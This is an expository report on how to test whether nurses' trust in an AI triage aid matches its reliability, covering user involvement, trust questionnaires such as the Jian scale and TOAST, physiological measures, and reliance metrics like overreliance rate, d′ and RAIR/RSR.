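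Users may not like the best division of work between them and the AI. Nurses might want advice about children because they find children hardest to judge. The hospital would do better to discuss this disagreement with them before it signs a contract that promises advice for all patients and plans its staffing around that advice.

Users' views can also show which decisions a person should keep. In one of MITRE's examples, users trusted a military targeting system more because a person had to approve each target. That trust could be justified if the person catches mistakes, but a late test might show that the approvals had become routine.

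Mock-ups let nurses try the aid while its advice still comes from a script. The FDA accepts very simple mock-ups at this stage and allows participants to think aloud as they work. It rules out thinking aloud in the final test because people do not normally work that way. For 20 adults and 20 children, the team could script wrong advice about two of the adults and eight of the children, matching the reliability it expects. If nurses finish without noticing that the advice is less reliable for children, the team can try several ways of showing this before engineers build the screens.

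A mock-up might have exposed the problems in two of MITRE's examples. Users of a mapping tool thought its output was correct but didn't know whether an area marked red meant they should never go there or only take extra care. In another system, developers removed the raw data from a display when they introduced AI. Users protested because they had relied on that data to see what the AI was missing, and the developers put it back.

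The team cannot predict the final overreliance rate from a mock-up, because scripted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than the model's own. Once a first model exists, the team can show users its real errors. Nurses might notice that many of the children the aid wrongly recommends discharging had taken fever medicine shortly before arriving, so their temperatures looked normal. Developers could then add recent medicines to the data, or the hospital could list them as an operating condition. If nobody notices this pattern until the final test, the developers have to retrain the model and the hospital has to test it again.

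Nurses can also spot cases where the supposed right answer is wrong. MITRE describes a system for which inexperienced analysts labelled the training data. They had to choose an answer even when unsure and could not record their doubts, so users lost trust in the system. Experienced users could have objected during the labelling.

When the team shows users the aid's errors, it should also tell them how many cases the errors came from. Otherwise, a nurse who spends an afternoon looking at 30 mistakes from several hundred cases may conclude that the aid is usually wrong.

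Users' questions in these sessions are good material for introductory training. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and weaknesses, its general point of view and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they learn about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as how strict a colleague's standards are.

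One of MITRE's examples suggests why this kind of information matters. A military system always recommended the most dangerous threat it could not rule out, and a junior user who did not know this nearly caused an unnecessary emergency. A user who knew about this tendency would interpret the same advice differently.

The FDA expects manufacturers to finish the training materials before the final test, so that the test covers the training users will receive. If the hospital rewrites the training afterwards, the result no longer applies there. GAMA warns that crews who hear a lot about one alert while training for the test will expect it to appear. Likewise, a reminder about children just before the test would make nurses look more careful than they are on an ordinary shift. If nurses need the reminder, it belongs in the training for all staff.

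For development work, GAMA prefers test pilots first and airline pilots last, except when the aim is to check early assumptions about users. This ranking is in tension with its view that involving airline pilots early has significant benefits. The ranking is partly about safety, since only test pilots are normally qualified to fly an experimental aircraft, and partly about cost. The safety reason does not apply to a mock-up of a triage aid, so a hospital has less reason to begin with substitutes for the intended users.

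### Whether early involvement calibrates trust

Involving users early can make an aid more useful and remove faults, but there is much less evidence that it makes their trust follow the aid's reliability.

In *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) describe how they compiled MITRE's list from incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI at work. They interviewed eight users of AI (four in defence and intelligence, three in aviation and one in healthcare), each of whom described one incident in detail. They added 29 cases from earlier publications, which included interviews about intelligence work, and 30 from a public database of AI incidents. From these 67 cases they drew 101 items, which they merged into 53.

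Some interviewees who discussed intelligence work connected trust with involvement. One said that former targeting officers had helped develop the models for an analysis system, and this is listed as a reason the system became more trustworthy. Another blamed a system's failure on developers who had not involved its users enough. These accounts are believable, but they can't show that involvement was the cause, because a project that involves experts may also have more money, better data or a more patient sponsor.

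Gaining users' trust is also different from calibrating it. One user told the interviewers that a cleaner, sleeker interface would increase their trust more than a better algorithm would. Trust gained that way would be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. Another user gained confidence in a poor algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect. This confidence may be much closer to calibrated trust, since someone who knows how a system usually fails can allow for those failures.

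The choice of incidents also favours cases where people lost trust. For the database cases, Dorton and Stanley generally required an identifiable person or group who had lost trust in an identifiable system, so people who trust a bad system and never find out will not appear. They made one exception, for a driver who died in an automated vehicle after expressing great trust in it. They do not claim that the list shows how common or important each problem is, and they call for more research into how teams should use it. The list is a good source of questions to ask, but it does not show that asking them improves anyone's calibration.

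The interviews with pathologists have a similar limit, since the information people want may not help them decide. But the pathologists asked for information directly related to reliability, such as where the model was weak. Testers could check whether that information helps by giving it to half of a group and comparing how well each half tells right advice from wrong.

The US Army has given real users early access to immature technology, with mixed results. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in a crewed vehicle worked with uncrewed armed vehicles. The crews took part in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. They often reached qualifying gunnery scores, but measures of trust across crew members were low to moderate. The soldiers did many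 tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology despite substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to the soldiers.

The soldiers' caution was well calibrated if the automation often failed, but they were underusing it if it worked well on the tasks they did by hand. A tester cannot tell which was true from trust ratings and gunnery scores alone. The tester would also need to know how often the automation succeeded at each task and how well the soldiers did the same task themselves.

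The experiment also points to a possible drawback of involving users early. Soldiers or nurses who stop using a poor first version may still distrust it after its developers have fixed it, because trust has little chance to grow without use. A project team can reduce that risk by telling people which version they are seeing and later showing them what has changed. Choosing different people for the next round may still be best.

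Being involved could also make people trust an aid too much. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to forecast accurately, for example how well students had done on a standardised test. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. In the first study, about a third chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them slightly.

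People with some control over the model also made better forecasts, because they used it more and it generally forecast better than they did. In a second study, participants were about as willing to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentile points as when they could move them by 10. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct large mistakes.

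Helping to design an aid is different from adjusting its forecasts, but it may give people the same sense of control. The triage example shows how people can become more willing to use an aid without getting better at telling when to follow it. Suppose an average nurse follows the aid in half of all cases, chosen without regard to age, and judges the rest herself. After taking part in the design, she follows it in three-quarters.

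| Share of cases in which she follows the aid | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | All patients right | Children right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 66% | 16% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| Three-quarters | 83% | 8% | 73.1% | 61.9% |

The nurse makes more right decisions overall because the aid is better than she is on average, but she also accepts more of its mistakes and does worse with children. A project team that counted only how often nurses used the aid would call her involvement a success, even though she is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

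Involving nurses early could improve calibration by producing a better aid, with clearer screens and more useful training, and by teaching the participants how the aid fails. Only the first benefit would reach nurses who did not take part. If six nurses help to design an aid that 60 will use, testing those six would exaggerate the benefit for the other 54. The six should therefore stay out of the final test, for the same reason that GAMA excludes pilots who worked on the design.

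No controlled comparison of early and late user involvement seems to exist for decision aids. A hospital could run part of one fairly cheaply by randomly assigning nurses to either design sessions or their normal work, then giving everyone the same finished aid, training and test. A difference between the groups would show how taking part affects the nurses, but not whether their involvement improved the aid. To find that out, several teams would have to build similar aids from the same data, some with nurses involved from the start and others with nurses involved only at the end, and test every aid on nurses who had never seen it.

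## Measuring trust with questionnaires, interviews and physiological signals

A test against the triage requirement will show which advice nurses accept, but not what they believe about the aid. Those beliefs may affect what nurses do after the hospital changes its staffing or updates the software. Researchers usually measure them with questionnaires, which are used in 89% of publications on trust in AI, according to an estimate quoted by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. Users rate their agreement with statements, called items, such as "The system is dependable", usually from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score.

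*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by McGrath, Lack and colleagues, cites a review that counted 30 trust scales, as well as many single questions. Scores from different scales may not be comparable. In *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2025) compared the most widely used scale with one by Chancey and colleagues and found that they measure different kinds of trust.

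### What validation involves

To validate a scale, researchers examine its factor structure, meaning which items people answer alike. If people who call an aid dependable also tend to call it reliable, the two items probably reflect one underlying opinion, or factor. Researchers also check internal consistency, which is how closely the items agree with each other overall. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, it is:

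alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha above 0.8 counts as good, but it does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose a 12-item scale has five items about one subject and seven about another. Answers correlate at 0.7 within each group and not at all between the groups. The average correlation over the 66 pairs of items is 0.33, so alpha is 0.85, although the total score mixes two unrelated opinions.

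The most important check for a tester is whether questionnaire scores predict what people do. Researchers often check something easier instead, such as whether the scores predict answers to other questionnaires.

### The 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most widely used scale first appeared in a US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), and a journal published it in 2000. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped choose 96 words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared the strongest words in pairs. Jian and colleagues then turned clusters of similar words into 12 items, of which seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive".

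Ratings of the words for trust and for distrust correlated at about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the unfavourable items, turning a 2 into a 6, and average all 12 items. But nobody in these studies rated an actual system, so the correlation describes only what the words mean. A nurse may know that "reliable" and "misleading" are opposites and still find the triage aid reliable with adults and misleading with children.

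When people rate particular systems, their answers form two factors, trust and distrust. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study of 60 students that found this, and reports the same result from 503 questionnaires that 91 people had completed in US Army experiments.

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on modern AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, and results for the cars were similar. So the scale can distinguish a good system from a terrible one, but the study provides little evidence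 on whether it can distinguish 90% reliability from 80%.

A single-factor model fitted the answers poorly. Its CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.89, while a model with separate trust and distrust factors reached 0.95, the usual minimum. The RMSEA, another index, improved from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, but still missed the recommended limit of 0.06. Both groups of items had good internal consistency, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.88. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never to combine them.

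People with very different views of an aid can get similar combined scores. A new nurse who has no opinion yet might answer 2 to every item, which gives 3.67 after the distrust items are reversed. A nurse with long experience of the aid might answer 5 to every trust item and 6 to every distrust item because she has seen it do well with adults and badly with children. Her score is 3.75, close to the new nurse's, but she may already know when to follow the aid, while the new nurse still needs experience with it.

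The second factor could also come from the wording, since people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue for separating trust from distrust on theoretical grounds. In one of the Army experiments, with 20 participants, trust scores followed how reliable people thought the system was in all four trials, while distrust scores did so clearly in only one. This is weak evidence for two separate attitudes, because poorly worded distrust items would produce the same pattern. Reporting two scores is sensible either way, since readers can still calculate the combined score from them.

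In 2025, McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, using written descriptions of AI applications, but they still averaged all 12 items. They then cut the scale to three items for use during a task. These items cover how confident users feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The short version had an alpha of 0.97 and distinguished good systems from bad, but it cannot measure distrust separately because all three items are worded favourably.

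Some of the 12 items are poorly suited to decision aids. "I am familiar with the system" had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' studies, as might be expected, since people can be familiar with something they don't trust. Items about deception require users to judge intent, but participants in the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) could not tell whether an assistant's false claims came from malicious instructions or honest error. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale biases ratings upwards, so a score above the midpoint doesn't by itself show that users trust an aid.

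Researchers often alter the scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify an established trust questionnaire, and add that researchers rarely check the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers this scale, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Replacing "the system" with "the triage aid" probably does little harm, but a hospital that drops the unfavourable items or uses five answer options instead of seven can no longer compare its scores with published ones.

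### The nine-item TOAST

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its questions cover understanding and performance rather than deception and intent.

| | Jian, Bisantz and Drury | TOAST |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Seven favourable, five unfavourable | Four on understanding, five on performance |
| Examples | "The system is dependable"; "The system is deceptive" | "I understand the system's limitations"; "The system performs consistently" |
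| Origin of the items | People's ratings of words | Theory and research on how trust forms |
| Factors found | Trust and distrust | Understanding and performance |

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the first validation of TOAST in 2020. They gave it to one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample, and found the same two factors in both. TOAST scores also predicted scores on related psychological measures.

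TOAST lets testers distinguish low trust in the aid's performance from poor understanding of the aid. But its understanding items record how well users think they understand the aid. A nurse who has never noticed that the aid performs poorly for children may sincerely agree that she understands its limitations. The hospital can check her understanding by asking her to name a limitation.

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) compared TOAST scores with people's actual choices in an online experiment with 294 civilians. Participants could sort images of bullets and empty casings themselves or leave the job to a simulated AI called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. Some participants read an explanation of how Helper worked, while others read a text of similar length that did not explain it.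 Participants then chose whether to use Helper for one image at a time. In a later round, they chose for four images at once, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

Participants filled in TOAST before training and after each round. After the first round, scores had fallen among users of the 60% Helper and stayed about the same among users of the 90% Helper, as they should if TOAST reflects reliability. After the second round, scores fell in both groups, although Helper's reliability had not changed. This may have been because of the penalties, or because people could no longer decide case by case. Either way, a drop in TOAST scores does not prove that users have noticed a drop in reliability.

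Porter and Fealing also measured how much each person's use of Helper changed as the penalties rose. This change did not correlate with the final TOAST score (r = −0.03). With 294 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so any link is probably too weak to be useful. This is limited evidence against TOAST, because each person's measure was based on at most 15 choices and was therefore noisy. It also reflected how people responded to higher penalties, not how much they used Helper overall. People sorted by hand in more than half of the blocks at every penalty, perhaps because they found the images easy to tell apart.

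The evidence so far supports using TOAST to record what people think of an aid, but not to predict what they will do with it. In an April 2022 summary, its developers Porter and Fealing had recommended it for any person using any system, including to predict misuse and disuse.

### Wording, timing and conditions

The hospital can get clearer answers by naming the aid and the task in each question, for example by asking "Do you trust the triage aid's advice to discharge a child?" instead of "Do you trust the system?" *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot study of office tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious email, in which questions about a particular machine and task gave results that were easier to interpret.

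Asking nurses how trusting they are in general is a poor substitute for measuring their trust in the AI aid itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. In the paper's first experiment, people rated their trust after every decision, to test if the rating predicted whether they would switch to the AI's answer on the next problem.

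People who rate their trust before using the aid are rating their expectations, and a single rating at the end can miss a temporary collapse in trust. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (Ficke, Addis and colleagues, 2023) describes an hour-long simulated rescue mission in which a person works with drones and ground robots. Participants complete an eight-item trust scale before, halfway through and after the mission. Every ten minutes, they also answer one question about their trust in each robot and one about their trust in the whole team. The robots make serious mistakes at about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, so the short ratings should show how quickly trust falls and whether it recovers.

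Frequent questions interrupt the work, and people may stop answering carefully. One of the Army experiments that Wright and colleagues combined gave participants the 12-item scale up to 22 times. The researchers discarded 95 of that experiment's 308 questionnaires because the answers were contradictory, identical or implausibly fast or, in some cases, came from stand-ins for missing participants. For the triage test, a reasonable compromise would be to ask one short question after every ten patients and give TOAST at the end.

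The ratings also have to cover the aid's different operating conditions. If adults and children arrive in mixed order, a single rating for "the last ten patients" combines both groups, so the nurse has to rate the aid separately for each group.

### Asking users to estimate the aid's reliability

Nobody can say whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high for an aid that is right 75% of the time, because the two numbers have different units. Raees and Papangelis describe a trust score as a broad impression of a system, whereas good reliance means judging in each case whether to rely on the aid. Separate scores for adults and children can show whether trust is lower where the aid is less accurate, but not whether it is low enough.

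Testers can avoid the problem of units by asking for a number: "Out of 100 children, for how many do you think the aid's advice is right?" They can then subtract the aid's measured reliability from the answer. Four nurses might give these estimates for an aid that is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children:

| Nurse | Adults | Children | Average of the two | Adults minus children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
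| A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| B | 60% | 90% | 75% | −30 points |
| C | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| D | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Measured reliability | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |

On average, nurses A and B are perfectly calibrated, but A sees no difference in the aid's accuracy between adults and children, and B reverses the difference. Nurse D has the worst average, but if she and nurse C knew their own accuracy, both would follow the aid only for adults, which is the best rule for an average nurse. Testers should therefore also ask nurses to estimate their own accuracy with each group.

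Some evidence suggests that people can usefully estimate how often an adviser makes mistakes. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants' estimates of how often human advisers made mistakes correlated with the advisers' actual records, but their ratings of the advisers' reliability and their use of the advice did not. These results may not carry over to AI.

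A nurse can also give a wrong estimate after judging her own experience correctly. If she sees the aid's advice on 20 children, she should expect it to be right for 12, but the actual number will fall between 8 and 16 about 96% of the time. A nurse who saw 16 right answers and estimates 80% has judged her sample correctly, but the sample was unrepresentative. Testers should compare each estimate with both the aid's measured reliability and the cases that the nurse saw. If she never found out which advice was right, her estimate will rest largely on what she expected beforehand.

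Asking a question can also influence the answer. A nurse asked for separate figures for adults and children may guess that the aid performs differently for each group, even if she hadn't noticed a difference. It is safer to ask after she has made all her decisions, and to start with an open question, such as whether she trusted the aid less for any kind of patient.

### What interviews add

Interviews can show why trust and reliance differ. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud while evaluating answers from AI and human experts. The students doubted the AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it. They trusted human experts more but used them less, because social barriers made it harder to ask a person. From a questionnaire alone, researchers might have overlooked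 these barriers and concluded that the students needed to trust experts more.

A nurse might similarly say that she followed advice she doubted because overriding it meant filling in a form. The hospital could then change the form, whereas training her to be more sceptical would achieve little. Nurses may also mention operating conditions that nobody thought to test.

People do not always know why they made a decision and may invent a plausible reason afterwards. Interviewers can reduce this risk by replaying particular cases, asking a nurse what she looked at, and comparing her account with the recording. Few hospitals could interview enough nurses to estimate how common each reason is.

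### Heart rate, skin and gaze

Sensors can monitor a person continuously without interrupting their work. Ficke and colleagues use an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and a skin conductance sensor, whose readings rise with sweating. They cite a 2018 study that linked several heart measures to lower trust. They chose both sensors because frequent readings could help pinpoint when trust changes. Their framework also includes a separate criterion for whether the signals can distinguish trust from other states. They planned to test this by comparing the signals with trust ratings and with unrelated measures such as team cohesion.

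Eye trackers can show how much a person checks an aid. According to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, earlier data suggested that people who trust automation more look at it less. The paper combines results from several studies to examine this link separately for trust in what automation does, how it works and why its designers built it.

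But workload affects the same signals. If three ambulances arrive together, a nurse's heart rate may rise while her opinion of the aid stays the same. She may also look at the aid less because she has no time, trusts it, or has decided to ignore it.

To separate trust from workload, the hospital would have to vary workload and the aid's reliability independently. Nurses could work with few or many patients waiting, and with a version of the aid that is right 90% or 60% of the time. A physiological signal is useful as a measure of trust only if it changes with the aid's reliability when the number of patients stays the same. Even then, it might reflect alarm about a very sick child more than doubt about the advice. At most, a hospital can use sensors to find moments to ask nurses about in interviews. Sensors cannot show whether a nurse thinks the aid is right for 60% or 90% of children.

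### How well reported trust predicts reliance

Trust scores predict people's stated intentions very well. In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, participants read about an AI application, then rated their trust in it and their intention to follow its recommendations. Statistical models explained 32% to 64% of the variation in intention without trust scores, and 70% to 88% with them. But "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, and participants rated them minutes apart without having to act on either.

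Predictions of actual behaviour are much weaker. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier research and found that the average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was "quite low". For automation that is always present, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists trust as only one influence on dependence, along with the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's previous experience.

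In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust correlated at 0.425 with how often people agreed with the AI, so trust explains about 18% of the variation in agreement. If both measures are normally distributed, about 64% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average agreement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This correlation is too weak for a hospital to use trust scores to identify which of its nurses rely on the aid too much.

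Even this correlation may be misleading. Within the groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, people with more trust agreed with the AI slightly less often. The overall correlation may therefore come from differences between groups. A hospital that pooled data from two wards could see the same pattern if nurses in one ward had received better training, which led them to trust the aid more and agree with it more often. Low trust also need not mean low agreement, because people who distrust the AI may check its advice and accept it when they find it is right. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

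*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows the clearest gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants' ratings mostly matched how much they relied on the assistant. But in the first experiment, participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. If nurses behaved like this, a questionnaire would show healthy scepticism while the aid's mistakes continued to harm patients, so the hospital also has to count how often nurses accept wrong advice.

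## Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

To find out how often nurses accept wrong advice, testers need to know what the aid advised in each case, what the nurse finally decided and what the right answer was. Suppose a hospital tests three versions of its triage aid, each on 100 adults and 100 children. All three use the same model, which gives right advice for 150 patients and wrong advice for 50, but their screens differ. Version 1 shows only "admit" or "discharge". Version 2 words the advice more confidently, and version 3 also lists any findings that count against it.

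Testers can calculate four basic rates from the final decisions:

agreement rate = advice accepted ÷ all advice

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

final accuracy = (right advice accepted + wrong advice rejected) ÷ all decisions

The formula for accuracy works because there are only two options, so a nurse who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision.

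| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 150) | 120 | 135 | 126 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | 30 | 38 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 86.5% | 70.5% |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 76% | 30% |
| Underreliance rate | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 73.5% | 80.5% |

Nurses agree with version 3 least often but make their best decisions with it. A hospital that measured only agreement would choose version 2, even though nurses using it are right less often than the 75% they would reach by following all the advice.

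Accuracy can also mislead. Version 2 beats version 1 by 3.5 points, which looks like better judgement. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that accuracy rises with agreement even among users who cannot tell right advice from wrong, provided the aid is right more than half the time. If such a user accepts a share *A* of the advice, and the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, then for two-way decisions:

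expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

If an aid is right 75% of the time, someone who accepted a random 75% of its advice would be right in 62.5% of cases. Accepting a random 86.5% would raise that to 68.25%. More confident wording can therefore improve decisions just by getting people to accept more advice.

The same gain in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in how often people accept advice. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people accept half the advice of an aid that is 70% reliable, and half their decisions are right. One change to the aid cuts acceptance to 30%, and people then accept only right advice. Another change raises acceptance to 90%, and all the advice people still reject is right. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

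### Discrimination

Testers can separate users' general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong with a measure from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If users accept right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. A companion measure, *c*, describes how far they lean towards accepting or rejecting:

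c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z(right advice accepted) | 0.84 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| z(wrong advice accepted) | 0.25 | 0.71 | −0.52 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| c | −0.55 | −0.99 | −0.24 |

Version 2 made nurses more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, but no better at telling them apart. Version 3 improved their discrimination. If every decision is independent, the 95% interval for version 1's d′ runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so chance could easily explain the tiny difference from version 2, while version 3's lead is hard to attribute to chance.

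Version 2's pattern also occurs in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations changed people's readiness to accept wrong advice about as much as their readiness to accept right advice. In one comparison, people corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against interpreting its result as better discrimination between right and wrong advice.

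A small test may produce a rate of 0% or 100%, which makes *z* infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied this correction when measuring how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones.

### What users would have decided anyway

Suppose nurses judge the same 200 patients before seeing any advice. They correctly judge 100 of the 150 patients for whom the aid's advice will be right and 35 of the 50 for whom it will be wrong, for a total of 135 correct decisions, or 67.5%. If they then ignored the aid, testers would count them as accepting 100 pieces of right advice and 15 pieces of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.96. This is higher than for versions 1 and 2, even though these nurses never used the aid, because a d′ calculated from final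 decisions partly measures how good the nurses are at triage.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make the same objection to the usual rates of accepting right and wrong advice. Their answer is a two-step procedure, borrowed from research on how people take advice from each other. The user decides, sees the advice and then decides again. Cases in which the first decision already matches the advice drop out, because nobody can tell whether the user then relied on the aid or on themselves. The remaining cases give two rates:

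relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions changed to match right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

With version 1, the nurses' first answer is wrong in 50 cases where the advice is right, and they switch to the advice in 20 of them, so RAIR is 40%. Their first answer is right in 35 cases where the advice is wrong, and they keep it in 20 of them, so RSR is 57%. We can calculate the other versions' rates if we assume that the nurses make the same first decisions with each version and never abandon an answer that matches the advice.

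| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 40% (20 of 50) | 70% (35 of 50) | 52% (26 of 50) |
| RSR | 57% (20 of 35) | 34% (12 of 35) | 100% (35 of 35) |
| d′ where nurse and aid first disagree | −0.07 | 0.12 | 2.25 |

The last row follows *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts accepted advice only where the person and the AI initially disagree. The figures include the correction for extreme rates. Nurses using version 1 switched to 40% of the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

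Version 3 looks better by this method. Its nurses accepted wrong advice 15 times, an overreliance rate of 30%, but each time the advice matched a mistake they had already made on their own. The aid therefore introduced no new mistakes. More triage training might prevent those 15 mistakes, but teaching the nurses to be more sceptical of the aid would not.

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI. They chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, people's RSR was 72%, which the paper takes as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. They kept 70% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, so they mostly stuck with their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

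Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR to 39%, a borderline significant increase, while RSR barely changed, at 69%. This suggests that the highlights slightly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which they could barely do without them. Even with the highlights, people using the AI were not significantly more accurate than people alone. The task was probably too hard to show a much larger improvement, since people spot fake hotel reviews only slightly better than chance.

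In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on the features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look successful and left out the lower RSR.

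### Deciding once or twice

The two-step procedure has become standard. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In four experiments, some of which used both methods, people decided only once, with the advice in front of them.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice changes how they behave, because they have already thought about the case and may be reluctant to abandon their answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deciding first may reduce overreliance, and suspect that it contributed to the low RAIR in their own study. If nurses will see the advice as soon as they open a patient's record, a two-step test will probably make them look more independent than they will be at work. The two-step test is realistic if the real aid hides its advice until the nurse has decided.

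Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the one-step procedure because many real decisions include no separate human judgement before the advice. But it doesn't show what the user would have decided alone. Testers could have nurses judge all the patients alone and then judge them again with the aid, but the nurses may remember the patients and their earlier answers.

A control group avoids both problems. The hospital randomly assigns some nurses to judge the same patients without the aid, and every nurse decides once. *Beyond AI advice* used this kind of comparison for data that lacked first decisions. In the triage example, the control group is wrong about 50 of the 150 patients for whom the aid's advice is right, and nurses using version 1 are wrong about 30. The aid has therefore corrected 20 of 50 mistakes, or 40%, the same as the RAIR. Where the advice is wrong, the control group makes 35 right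 decisions and nurses using version 1 make 20, so the aid has spoiled 15 of 35 right decisions, or 43%.

However, the comparison shows only the net change across a group and gives no figures for individual nurses. If right advice led one nurse to correct a mistake and annoyed another into making one, the two would cancel out. These limits are acceptable when deciding whether an aid is fit for use, because the nurses in the test work as they would on a shift.

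### Splitting the results by operating condition

Nurses using version 1 accept 150 of the 200 pieces of advice. Suppose that 75 of these concern adults and 75 concern children:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the aid | 90% | 60% |
| Right advice accepted | 70 of 90 | 50 of 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 10 | 25 of 40 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 65% |

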